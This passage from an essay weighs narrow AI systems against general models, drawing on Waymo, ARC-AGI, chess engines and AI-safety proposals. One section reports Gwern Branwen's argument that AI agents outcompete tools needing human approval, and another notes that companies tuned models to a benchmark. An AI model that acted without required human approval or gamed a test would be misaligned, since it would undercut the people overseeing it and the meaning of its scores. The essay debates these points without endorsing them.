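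Waymo's recalls suggest that self-driving cars sometimes fail for reasons other than a lack of broad knowledge. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they could drive into standing water on faster roads. According to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?*, the software recognized the hazard and slowed down, but did not stop. A month later Waymo issued another recall because some cars had passed ramp-closure signs and entered freeway construction zones (CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Learner drivers know to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing, but in November the US road-safety regulator began examining whether a 2025 software fix to make Waymo's cars do so had worked, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall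 query*).

Waymo's safety record looks good despite these failures, although most of the evidence is the company's own. In 2025 it claimed less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. California counted 201 collisions of any severity in the third quarter, or 6 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters with comparable published data.

Waymo's system is narrow in range, but it now uses general models in several places. Waymo began with specialized modules for tasks such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights, and gradually replaced them with a few large models. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a component trained with the help of Gemini for unusual scenes. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane is clear, this component can signal that the car should turn around. Waymo also built its newest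 simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes and was trained on a huge variety of videos (Waymo, 2026). The simulator can therefore generate events that Waymo's cars have never encountered, including a tornado and an elephant on the road.

General models were probably not necessary for driverless taxis in a limited area, since Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020, three years before Google released Gemini. General models may matter more as the service spreads to places with more unusual driving situations. Waymo has not published an ablation showing how much Gemini contributes.

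Driving also shows how much the quality of a simulator matters. In a replay of a recorded drive, the other cars don't react to the robotaxi. Waymo uses simulations in which they do, and another AI system, called the Critic, judges the driving. Even so, Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says nothing can substitute for driving without a person in the car. With a perfect simulator, AlphaZero surpassed the best chess program within hours, while Google's self-driving project began in 2009 and its successor, Waymo, is still expanding city by city.

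Waymo's rivals Tesla, Wayve and Waabi think they can reach self-driving faster with a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands. In *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that such systems did not meet Waymo's safety standard. Axios noted that stricter standards would favour the company with the longest record, and that the question remains open. A network trained to steer a car is also narrow, so the outcome would not decide between narrow systems and general models.

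### General models learn from checkers too

Developers used to improve general models mainly with more text and with people's judgements of their answers. They now also use reinforcement learning on problems that a program can mark. The model writes many attempts at a problem, the program marks each one, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 204 and 5 of the model's 64 attempts end in 204, training makes those five more likely and the rest less likely. AlphaGo's self-play training worked in much the same way, with a won game in place of a correct answer.

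Pretraining matters more here than it did for AlphaZero. AlphaZero could start from random moves and still get useful feedback, because some of those games ended with a winner. A network that wrote random text would almost never solve a mathematics problem, so the checker would have almost nothing to reward. Pretraining on a broad range of text makes the model good enough to start learning from practice.

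In January 2025, DeepSeek reported training a pretrained language model by reinforcement learning, mostly on math and programming problems whose answers a program could check, without first showing it worked solutions. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, a math contest for American high school students, rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. OpenAI's o3 also programmed much better than o1 after more reinforcement learning, but this evidence is less clear because OpenAI did not separate the effect of this training from other changes.

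The gains are not always so large. Reinforcement learning did little for NVIDIA's small model in 2026, presumably because the model had already learned from worked solutions much of what it could have learned through practice.

General models can also write their own checkers, as o3 did when it wrote slower programs to test its solutions against. A model that can write a test for a new problem depends less on checkers that people built in advance, such as Lean, at least in programming, where running a test takes very little compute.

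Easy checking no longer separates tasks for narrow systems from tasks for general models. In mathematics and programming, where a program can check the work, general models reached gold-medal level first. The gold-medal proofs of 2025 were written in ordinary prose, which Lean cannot check, and neither company published enough to show whether the models had learned to write them from practice on checkable problems alone or also from other kinds of grading.

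How easily a task can be checked still helps predict whether AI of either kind will do it well. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much better at tasks that are easy to verify. But where narrow systems remain ahead, it is now for other reasons. Chess is as easy to check as any task, but developers have little reason to train general models on it. In driving, Waymo found that models like Gemini reason well about a scene but are too slow to control a car and poor at judging space. Practice on real roads also puts people at risk, while a model can fail at a programming problem thousands of times without harming anyone.

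## Does the bitter lesson favour general models, or only general methods?

The bitter lesson favours general methods, and a general method can produce narrow systems. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that methods that use growing computing power beat methods built on human knowledge of the task. He did not argue that one model should do everything, and AlphaZero, which trains a separate network for each game, is among the best examples of his claim. Others have since argued that only broadly trained models can use all the computing power now available, which has so far held up better for language than for chess.

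### Sutton's four cases

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew the bitter lesson from four fields. In chess, massive search beat programs built around human understanding of the game, and the researchers who had built those programs complained that brute force was neither a general strategy nor how people played. The same happened in Go twenty years later, with the addition of self-play. In a US government speech-recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers stopped programming systems to look for edges and other predefined shapes once neural networks could learn what to look for.

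Sutton's explanation is that computing power seems fixed over the few years a research project lasts, so adding knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. This works at first, but progress levels off while computers keep getting cheaper, and eventually a method that can use the extra computing power does better. He named two such kinds of method, search and learning.

Sutton's account of chess is too simple, because Deep Blue's team put chess knowledge ahead of speed after losing in 1996. Go fits his argument better, since AlphaGo Zero became stronger than its predecessors without training on human games. Translation also fits better, because programs improved by learning from examples.

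Narrow systems won in all four of Sutton's fields. A speech recognizer, for example, could not play Go. When Sutton praised "general purpose methods", he was describing the procedure for building a system.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Sutton on this in a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that MuZero was a general framework for training specialized players. Sutton replied that the idea was completely general and that DeepMind had not set out to build one agent for all the games. He compares an agent to a person living in one world, where chess and Atari are different situations. He also admitted that researchers have no good automatic way to make what a system learns in one situation help it in another. Sutton's goal is therefore a general agent, but the successes he cites in the essay don't show that his approach can produce one.

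### Why computing power might favour breadth

If computing power decides which system wins, the advantage goes to the one that can use the most of it. A Go program can use almost any amount because it can keep playing games against itself, but a translation program runs out of translated sentences, and further training on the same ones adds little. Pretraining avoids this limit by letting a network train on text about nearly any subject. Patel said that many people have read Sutton's essay as a justification for building ever larger language models.

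Economic incentives also favour general models. If automating one task is worth a million dollars, nobody will spend more than that on training a system for it, but a company whose model can do a thousand such tasks could justify spending a billion.

Scores on Winograd schemas jumped once researchers used pretrained models, which supports this argument. But a specialist system can also start from a pretrained model, as Tencent's translation models do. The argument is therefore good evidence for broad training, but weaker evidence that the finished system should be broad.

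### Are language models an example of the lesson?

Sutton himself is unsure. He told Patel that language models clearly use massive computation, but that they also take in a great deal of human knowledge by learning from what people have written. Adding more of that knowledge improves the models and feels good to developers, which to Sutton looks like the early stage of the pattern he described. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake language models eventually, which would make language models another example of a method that relies on human knowledge and loses out.

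Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and let it learn from experience afterwards. Sutton conceded that this is possible in principle, but said it has always turned out badly in practice because people get locked into the approach based on human knowledge.

The evidence on whether systems do better without human knowledge is mixed. In Go, the self-taught network overtook one trained on human moves, but DeepSeek's 2025 model gained from practice only because it had first learned from human text. General models also won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. When Patel raised this, Sutton replied that mathematics is a special case because a proof follows from its assumptions by computation, whereas a system has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world by observing them. His reply limits how far the mathematical results can be generalised, but it also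 concedes that starting from human knowledge worked in mathematics.

Five months earlier, in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) had divided the field's history into eras. (David Silver led the AlphaGo and AlphaZero projects.) In their account, programs in the "era of simulation", such as AlphaZero, discovered strategies that no person had taught them, but never got beyond closed problems with a precisely defined reward. In the "era of human data", language models gained breadth but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect a third era to combine that breadth with the ability to discover knowledge.

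They also argue that if a person rates an AI system's suggestions before anyone tries them, the system can't learn a strategy that the person undervalues. They propose basing rewards on results instead. An assistant might learn from exam scores if its user wants to learn Spanish, or from heart rate and sleep if its user wants to get fit. Because the user chooses the goal, the same agent could serve many purposes.

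Silver and Sutton do predict general systems, but they expect them to come from a general method of learning, not from training on a broad range of text. Silver has founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to try this. According to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Sequoia Capital, which has invested in the company, it uses no pretraining and no human data. Nobody has yet shown that this approach can produce a system with anything like a language model's range. The systems that have improved most since 2025 were built by adding reinforcement learning to a model pretrained on human text, which Sutton advised against.

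### Less knowledge, same focus

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, accept the bitter lesson but still expect specialized systems to win. One co-author is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of language models. They distinguish *domain knowledge*, which engineers have about a task and build into a system, from *domain specialization*, which means devoting the system to that task. They expect engineers to need less and less knowledge of proteins to build a program that predicts protein shapes, but think the program will still do better if it works only on proteins. They argue that folding proteins and folding laundry should be left to different AIs.

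The distinction between general methods and general models is sound, as AlphaZero shows. Its chess network started with little beyond the rules and trained only on chess. DeepMind's AlphaFold is a less clear example, because its designers built a good deal of biological knowledge into it.

Specialists will not necessarily keep their advantage, but Goldfeder and colleagues offer two theoretical reasons to think they will. One is a theorem, and the other is that tasks compete with each other inside a single model.

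### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a proof that all search and optimization methods do equally well when averaged over all possible problems, a result known as the No Free Lunch theorem. A similar result holds for learning. Suppose a program has seen the answers to the first three of four yes-or-no questions and has to predict the fourth. Of the 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers, exactly two match what it has seen, one with "yes" for the last question and one with "no". If all 16 sets are equally likely, any method of guessing will be right half the time.

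The theorem depends on the condition that all sets are equally likely. In the real world they aren't, since the same grammar, arithmetic and physics turn up in one task after another, which makes learning possible. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that the theorem rules out a system that is best at every computable problem. But they also use it to explain why specialists beat generalists at useful tasks, and it doesn't show that. A general model has to do well only at problems people have, and it can do badly at the vast number of patternless ones that nobody cares about. The theorem also applies to every learning method, including the self-supervised learning (learning from unlabelled data) that they recommend.

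Their other argument from limited resources is better. A system that spreads a fixed amount of training over more tasks has less for each. How much this matters depends on what the tasks share. Suppose half of a general model's training helps with every task and the other half is split equally among 1,000 tasks. Each task then benefits from 50.05 percent of the training, so a specialist with the same budget gets about twice as much for its task. If the general model has ten times the specialist's budget, each of its tasks gets about five times as much training as the specialist's task. If the tasks share nothing, each gets only one percent as much as the specialist's task, even with the larger budget.

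So the argument depends on how much the tasks overlap and how much more money goes into general models. Translation and question answering overlap a lot, but chess probably overlaps less with other tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues also point to *negative transfer*, in which learning one task makes a model worse at another, as happened with the fine-tuned T5. But they acknowledge that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a common structure, as chess training reportedly helped Qwen3-8B with mathematics. Tasks should also compete less for parameters as models grow.

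They also discuss models that send each piece of input to only some of their parameters, a common design for large language models. They see this design as an admission that generality doesn't work, and conclude that such models succeed through specialists hidden inside them. The parts do specialize in some sense, but not necessarily by task. When Mistral AI examined Mixtral, its model of this kind, it found no obvious division of labour by subject. Even if there were a chess section and a medical section, a user would still be using one model that developers had trained as a whole.

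### Tiny networks and coloured grids

ARC-AGI allows a direct comparison between specialised and general systems. Each puzzle in its first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

In June 2025, Wang, Li and colleagues reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* that a network with 27 million parameters scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1. They trained it on only about 1,000 puzzles, without pretraining, and it beat far larger general models such as Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o3-mini. To answer a puzzle, the network solved 1,000 versions of it with the grid rotated or the colours swapped, reversed those changes in the results, and submitted the two most common answers.

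HRM was very narrow. Its training included the worked examples from the puzzles it was tested on, but not the test answers, and each puzzle had its own label. It would have needed retraining to attempt a new puzzle. But the method was general, since the same design also learned Sudoku and mazes from 1,000 examples each.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried HRM on puzzles it keeps secret. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32 percent on them, and that the feature HRM is named for, two networks working at different speeds, made little difference. Most of the gain came from having the model revise its answer repeatedly during training, which raised accuracy from 19 to 39 percent.

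In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) built a simpler version around this finding. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has one small network that keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes. The network updates the notes several times, uses them to improve the draft, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. With 7 million parameters, it scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. A two-layer version solved 87.4 percent of hard Sudokus, while a four-layer version with twice as many parameters solved 79.5 percent. With only 1,000 training examples, the larger network probably memorized more of them.

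The table also includes CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 parameters. Its score and the human figures come from the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), and most of the earlier general-model scores come from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). A dash marks a score left out of the comparison.

| System | How it was built | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber (2020) | Search through hand-written grid operations | 17.0% | 1.6% |
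| ARChitects (2024) | Language model fine-tuned for ARC | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| CompressARC (2025) | Small network, no pretraining | 20–34% | – |
| HRM (2025) | Small network, no pretraining | 40.3% | 5% |
| TRM (2025) | Small network, no pretraining | 45% | 8% |
| Claude 3.7 (2025) | General model | 21.2% | 0.9% |
| o3-mini, high effort (2025) | General model | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| o3, medium effort (2025) | General model | 53.0% | 3.0% |
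| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | General model | – | 37.6% |
| Best general models of 2026 | General model | 98.5% | Over 90% |
| People, on average | – | 77% | About 75% |

The small networks' lead was smaller than it looked at the time. HRM, TRM and CompressARC were tested on public puzzles, while the 2025 general models in the table were tested on hidden ones, where HRM scored lower than it had on the public set. Even on the published figures, o3 beat TRM on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, TRM's 8 percent beat most general models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro at 4.9 percent, but xAI's Grok 4 had already reached about 16 percent. The test's designers also regard anything below 5 percent as noise, so by their standard most of the models TRM beat had scores too low to be meaningful.

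General models then pulled far ahead. Two months after TRM appeared, ARC Prize reported 37.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at $2.20 a puzzle. A system that the company Poetiq built on Gemini 3 Pro reached 54 percent, at $30 a puzzle. The winner of that year's contest, which limited entrants to about 20 cents a puzzle, scored 24.0 percent, according to ARC Prize. It combined a small fine-tuned language model with parts based on TRM. In 2026 general models passed 90 percent on ARC-AGI-2. They also became cheap to run on the older test, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent at 52 cents a puzzle. OpenAI reports 98.5 percent for its GPT-6 Astra.

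This looks like the pattern Sutton described, in which an ingenious design does well for a while before methods with more computing power overtake it by a wide margin. But the general models were specialized to a degree. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reported that AI companies were tuning their systems to the logic of these particular puzzles. The budgets were also very unequal, and nobody has spent a leading company's training budget on a pure ARC specialist. The results therefore show that a narrow focus did not make up for a large difference in resources, but not which approach would win with equal resources.

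*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* attributes the rise in ARC-AGI-1 scores to a shift from massive pretraining to more computation while a model is answering. That correctly describes what changed in 2024 and 2025, and TRM's repeated revisions are a small-scale example of the same approach. But the models that later passed 90 percent used both massive pretraining and more computation while answering, and their developers have published no ablation that separates the two effects.

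### Chess on a 1994 computer

Chess is the better test of whether specialized software has a lasting advantage, because engineers have worked on it for so long. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 forum post, describes an experiment with Stockfish 8, a 2016 chess engine that evaluates positions with a formula written by people. The experimenter limited how many positions the engine could search and had it play 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of itself and against older engines. He then matched each limit to the speed of past computers.

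At full speed on modern hardware, Stockfish 8 rated about 3400. When slowed to 68 million instructions a second, it played at Kasparov's level, about 2850. An ordinary desktop processor from 1994, the 100-megahertz 486, could run 70 million instructions a second. Three years later, Deep Blue needed 480 special chips to reach that level. Better software was therefore equivalent to roughly ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power.

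The experiment only simulated a 1994 computer. The experimenter kept the memory at modern levels, which overstates the old machine's performance, and matching positions searched to processors from 25 years earlier is inexact. He estimated that the computing figures were off by less than 50 percent, which is small beside a hundredfold difference. When he repeated the work in 2021, the curve moved but kept its general shape.

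The post contrasts the result with the view of Sutton, who it says thought clever algorithms were worth at most a factor of two. Sutton gave no such figure in his essay, but he did play down everything except scale, which was a mistake in chess. However, Stockfish's software improved through computing power as well as human insight. Its developers test a proposed change by having volunteers' computers play thousands of games with and without it, and keep the change only if the program wins more with it. So a lot of computing power went into choosing the software before anyone ran it on a slow machine.

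Stockfish's later history supports Goldfeder and colleagues. In 2020 its developers added a small neural network that had learned to evaluate positions. They later removed the hand-written formula, and with it decades of chess knowledge, as Sutton would have predicted, but the program still only plays chess. The best general models of 2026 rate only about 2200, even on Lichess's more generous scale. If the experiment is even roughly right, a desktop computer from 1994 running Stockfish 8 would beat all of them.

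## Does the record support building narrow superhuman systems instead of general AI?

The record only partly supports building narrow superhuman systems instead of general AI. Chess and Go show that a system can far surpass people at a task without general ability when developers can simulate the task well or have plenty of data on it. But general models now lead on most open-ended tasks, and many of today's narrow systems start from a general model or learn from one. The best-known proposals for building narrow systems also allow some general AI, and the dispute with critics is mostly about how capable and independent that AI should be.

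### Two arguments from the same history

The argument for narrow systems goes like this:

1. Experts expected tasks such as chess and Go to need general intelligence.
2. Narrow systems did them anyway, and now play far better than people.
3. The valuable tasks that machines can't yet do resemble chess and Go in the ways that matter.
4. So narrow systems can probably do those tasks too, and people can have the benefits without building general AI.

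The argument against them uses other cases:

1. On open-ended tasks, such as common sense and translation, general models beat or overtook the specialists.
2. Most of the valuable tasks that machines can't yet do are open-ended.
3. They resemble common sense and translation in the ways that matter.
4. So machines will need general intelligence, or at least great breadth, to do them.

The record is not a reason to build either narrow systems or general AI unless future tasks resemble past ones. People on both sides usually assume this resemblance without saying so, but they choose different past tasks for the comparison.

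Deep Blue refuted the claim that chess needs general intelligence, but one wrong forecast doesn't show that such forecasts are usually wrong. Even if expert forecasts of this kind were worthless, we wouldn't know which of the remaining tasks a narrow system could do. Board games also became famous tests partly because they have fixed rules and a clear winner, which most paid work lacks.

The argument against narrow systems has a gap too, because a general model's success doesn't show that the task needed breadth. General models have also had much larger budgets than the specialists they beat. If budgets stay unequal, as they probably will, lack of money rather than the nature of the task will hold narrow systems back.

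### What the proposals would build

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued for picturing advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded job, rather than as a single machine with goals of its own. He called this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). One of the services would develop new ones, by adapting a close match or training something new when no existing service fitted a request. A program that designs aircraft or translates text would not contain the system that developed it, so people could test it thoroughly before using it.

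Drexler drew his evidence from translation, a task that others had called AI-complete. He agreed that a perfect translator would need to know about psychology, history, chemistry and much else, but argued that it would still only turn one piece of text into another. He noted that Google had trained one network to translate 12 language pairs with no more parameters than its single-pair system. He concluded that developers can limit what a system does without limiting what it knows.

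Drexler's argument fits systems such as Tencent's translation models fairly well, since developers trained them broadly and then fine-tuned them for one job. It was less accurate as a forecast. Drexler has since acknowledged that he expected specialized systems to provide services such as translation, medical answers and programming help, but a single language model turned out to provide all of them.

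Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) is also not a plan for doing without general AI. In his 2018 EA Global talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in his term. He avoided "AGI" because people take it to mean an agent, a system that pursues goals on its own. In his view, a complete set of services that could also make new ones would be a general intelligence.

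The physicist Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he defines AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants governments to prevent it, mainly through legal caps on the computation companies use to train and run AI, and strict liability for the most dangerous systems. Developers could still build "Tool AI", which may have one or two of these properties at a high level but not all three.

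Aguirre's argument relies directly on the successes of narrow systems in Go, chess, poker, drone racing, and image and speech recognition. The *Engineering the future* chapter of his essay *Keep The Future Human* gives AlphaGo as an example of a capable system that is narrow and very controllable. He also says that AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's training computation, though OpenAI has never published GPT-4's figure. His main point is that science already has human experts. He argues that nuclear physics doesn't need an artificial nuclear physicist because physicists with better tools can do the work.

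Aguirre concedes that narrow systems may have exploitable weaknesses, as the attacks on KataGo showed, and that driving is narrow only in name, because a self-driving car needs extensive knowledge of the world to be reliable enough. His proposal would also permit general systems at about human level. His Tool AI is therefore much broader than AlphaGo, and the safety of a Go program is weak evidence about the safety of the other systems he would allow.

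Aguirre's last argument, which does not depend on the record, is that if some benefits do turn out to need AGI, people can wait until they know how to build it safely, and almost everyone will still enjoy them. He admits that slower cures for disease are "a real cost". Some people would die waiting for those cures, so how persuasive the argument is depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. He argues for purpose-built tools again in a later series of essays, *A Better Path for AI*, which he discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*.

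Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposes in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) building systems that "tend towards the domain specific" and have limited autonomy. He expects them to be easier to contain and to align with human interests than an unlimited superintelligence. His example is MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system for diagnosing difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It correctly diagnosed 85 percent of them, while doctors diagnosed about 20 percent and ordered more expensive tests.

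MAI-DxO is poor evidence for narrow systems, because its medical knowledge comes from a general model. It instructs a language model to act as a panel of doctors who suggest diagnoses, choose tests and challenge one another, as Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft described in a June 2025 paper. The best results came with OpenAI's o3, which scored about 79 percent without the panel. The panel added around seven points at its most accurate setting, and a cheaper setting saved a lot of money on tests. The doctors in the comparison worked without colleagues, reference books or AI tools, which probably widened the gap between them and MAI-DxO.

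The rest of Suleyman's plan isn't especially narrow either. One of his three leading applications is a companion for everyone that would help people learn, work and cope with everyday life. According to Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025), he also plans to build frontier models, meaning the most capable general models.

### Would narrow systems survive the competition?

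The writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He argued that agents will commercially outcompete AI that only gives information or advice and leaves people to act on it, because a system that waits for a person's approval is slower than one that acts at once. He also argued that agents will become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a problem, and when to run an experiment or look something up.

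Branwen's argument is mainly an objection to removing agency, and a narrow system can be an agent. AlphaGo chose its own moves, and Waymo's cars brake without a passenger's approval. Drexler's services include agents with bounded tasks, and Aguirre would allow autonomous systems that are narrow. The argument is stronger where people must approve each important decision, as both Aguirre and Suleyman would often require. It also suggests that agents will tend to become broader, because a system that can look up anything and use any software works better if it understands more. Aguirre makes a similar point in Keep The Future Human, that pushing hard on any one of autonomy, generality or intelligence tends to increase the other two.

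Cost and convenience also favour general models, because a user can often just describe a new job, while a specialist needs data, engineers and maintenance. IBM found how expensive this could be when it adapted Watson to medicine. Supporters of narrow systems can reply that a small specialist is often much cheaper per use, and that for a valuable task such as designing drugs, the cost of building one may be trivial compared with the benefit. An assistant could spare users the inconvenience by calling the right specialist, as a chatbot might call Stockfish, but they would still be relying on a general model.

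The third objection is that general models keep overtaking narrow systems. This happened in translation, medical exams, programming contests and the ARC-AGI puzzles, sometimes within a year. It has not happened in chess or protein structure prediction, and Goldfeder and colleagues expect narrow systems to win when resources are equal. A better reply is that narrow systems can be worth building even if general models overtake them. A program that diagnoses a disease better than any doctor remains useful after a general model does it slightly better.

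But being overtaken by general models does matter if companies are free to choose what to build. Suleyman admits that there is a "collective action problem", because developers of less safe systems may be able to move faster. Aguirre's answer is compute caps, which would stop general models from overtaking narrow ones through sheer size and make modular systems the practical choice. Competition is therefore a serious objection to building narrow systems voluntarily, but a weaker one if governments enforce that choice. The history of chess and translation can't show whether governments would do so, because that depends on politics.

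### In 1997 there was no general alternative

Deep Blue won the chess title when there were no general models to compete against. The two approaches described in Hsu's *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (1999), imitating human thinking and building faster hardware, both produced programs that only played chess.

Nobody could have pretrained a modern language model in 1997, even with the right design. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations. ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer that year, did roughly 10^12 a second, so it would have needed 3 × 10^11 seconds, or about 9,500 years. There would also have been too little training text, since the web was still small.

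Deep Blue is still a counterexample to Hofstadter, but the early narrow victories don't show which approach developers would have found easier if they had had both. The record since about 2018 is a fairer comparison because researchers could choose, and the results are mixed. Narrow systems succeeded first at protein structure prediction and driverless taxis, while models built on broad pretraining succeeded first on Winograd schemas and at the olympiads. This later record is biased too, because by then most of the industry's money was going into general models.

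### Narrow systems that start from a general one

Many recent narrow systems, including MedGemma, NVIDIA's 2026 programming model and AlphaProof, relied on a general model during training. A ban on general models would therefore also remove the usual starting point for narrow ones.

In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre suggests that under a computation limit, a developer might spend half the budget on general pretraining and the other half on a narrower range of tasks. The resulting system would be superhuman at those tasks, "backstopped by near-human general intelligence". He also quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thinks that models the size of GPT-4, with further fine-tuning, could power 20 or 30 years of economic growth. Under this plan, developers would stop making general models more powerful and specialize the ones they have.

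How much performance this would lose depends on the task. On Winograd schemas, moving from BERT to the better-pretrained RoBERTa added about 12 points, and specialized language systems built on a frozen general model might miss gains like that. Chess systems would lose much less, since Queen did not need GPT-5.6 Sol's explanations to play well.

Fine-tuned models often keep their other abilities. Fine-tuning is then not enough for people who choose narrow systems because those systems can't do dangerous things outside their job. Aguirre points out that once a company releases a model for anyone to modify, people can usually remove its safety measures too.

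### General models that build narrow tools

General models have also begun to do the engineering that narrow systems require. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic researcher tunes chess software to turn a 200 MHz Pentium Pro* reported an experiment by Nicholas Carlini, who had tested GPT-3.5's chess three years earlier. He obtained a mid-1990s PC with a 200-megahertz Pentium Pro processor and 64 megabytes of memory, and asked how well it could have played chess with better software.

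Carlini began with Crafty, a 1996 chess engine with public source code, and had Claude, Anthropic's general model, add features from modern engines. He then had Claude rewrite Stockfish, which is designed for modern processors, to use 32-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones and fit in the old machine's memory. Several rounds of optimization followed. The table gives estimated Elo ratings at different thinking times per move, with a dash where the article gives no figure.

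| Program on the Pentium Pro | 1 second | 10 seconds | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafty, original | 2000 | 2400 | – |
| Crafty, after Claude's changes | – | 3000 | – |
| Stockfish, adapted to run | 2500 | 3000 | – |
| Stockfish, optimized | 2850 | 3100 | almost 3200 |

By the Elo formula, a player rated 3200 should take about 91 percent of the points against an opponent rated 2800, which was roughly Kasparov's level. Draws count as half a point, so the player could win fewer than the nine games in ten that Tom's Hardware describes. Still, the gap is wide enough that an ordinary PC of the period, running today's software, would very probably have beaten Kasparov. The experiment also supports the earlier estimate, from a simulated old computer, of how much chess software had improved.

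Stockfish's developers had spent years on its search and evaluation, and the ideas Claude added to Crafty were already known, so Claude did not work out how to play chess at this level. Claude's contribution is clearest in Crafty, whose rating rose by 600 points on the same machine with the same thinking time. Claude itself plays far worse than the programs it modified.

The finished program fits Drexler's plan well. It runs on a thirty-year-old computer, only plays chess, and contains no part of the model that helped build it. Someone worried about what general AI might do in a hospital or a power station could use a general model in the laboratory to build a tool, then install only the tool. But that person would still need the general model, and a more capable one would presumably build better tools.

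AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, automates this kind of engineering. People supply a starting program and a second program that scores results, and Gemini models propose changes to the code. The result is usually a short piece of code for one job.

AlphaEvolve searched for ways to multiply grids of numbers in fewer steps. For two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers, it found a method that uses 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. In all, it improved the best known results for 14 grid sizes. DeepMind had worked on the same problem in 2022 with AlphaTensor, a specialized system adapted from AlphaZero, so in this case a general model with a checker did better than a narrow system from the same company.

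AlphaEvolve also wrote a scheduling rule for Google's data centres that the company says recovers 0.7 percent of their computing capacity. Google preferred the rule to a neural network partly because engineers can read and correct it. AlphaEvolve also sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, which shortened the training by about 1 percent. The narrow tools that a general model builds can therefore speed up the development of general models, which Aguirre wants to restrain.

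### What the record supports for three kinds of task

The case for narrow systems is strongest where developers have an accurate simulator. Chess and Go are the standard examples, but some useful tasks can be simulated accurately too. A tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, uses magnets to hold extremely hot gas in place. In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, trained a neural network in a simulator to control the magnets. They then ran it on a real tokamak, where it adjusted 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second and held the gas in several shapes.

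A language model would be far too slow for that job, and knowing about history or law would not help. The record supports building a narrow system here rather than waiting for a general one. It also suggests caution about trusting the simulator, since Waymo still needs real miles after billions of simulated ones. Controlling the gas is only a small part of running a power station, and the engineers who design the reactor, negotiate with regulators and deal with suppliers have no simulator for most of their work.

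The record is less clear for tasks with plenty of data but no exact simulator. GraphCast, a network that Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2023, can only forecast the weather. It learned from 39 years of global weather records, beat the leading European forecasting system on 90 percent of 1,380 measures of accuracy, and produces a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Like AlphaFold, it succeeded with data that others had spent decades collecting.

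Translation also had abundant data, but general models still overtook the specialized systems. The difference is probably how much of the knowledge a task needs is in its data. Records of temperature, pressure and wind contain most of what a forecaster uses, while pairs of translated sentences contain only some of what a translator uses, as Bar-Hillel's toy box showed. The record therefore supports building narrow systems for data-rich scientific problems, but suggests their lead will be shorter where the data is what people write or say. This rule is based on a handful of cases and could easily fail on the next one.

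The record gives the least support to building narrow systems for open-ended tasks, such as advising any patient about any complaint or acting as the companion Suleyman imagines. Watson could answer medical quiz questions but struggled with real patients' records. The systems that now handle a wide range of medical conversations all started from broad pretraining. For this kind of work, Drexler's version of the narrow approach is the realistic one. It gives a system broad knowledge but a limited job, and developers have to test whether the limits hold.

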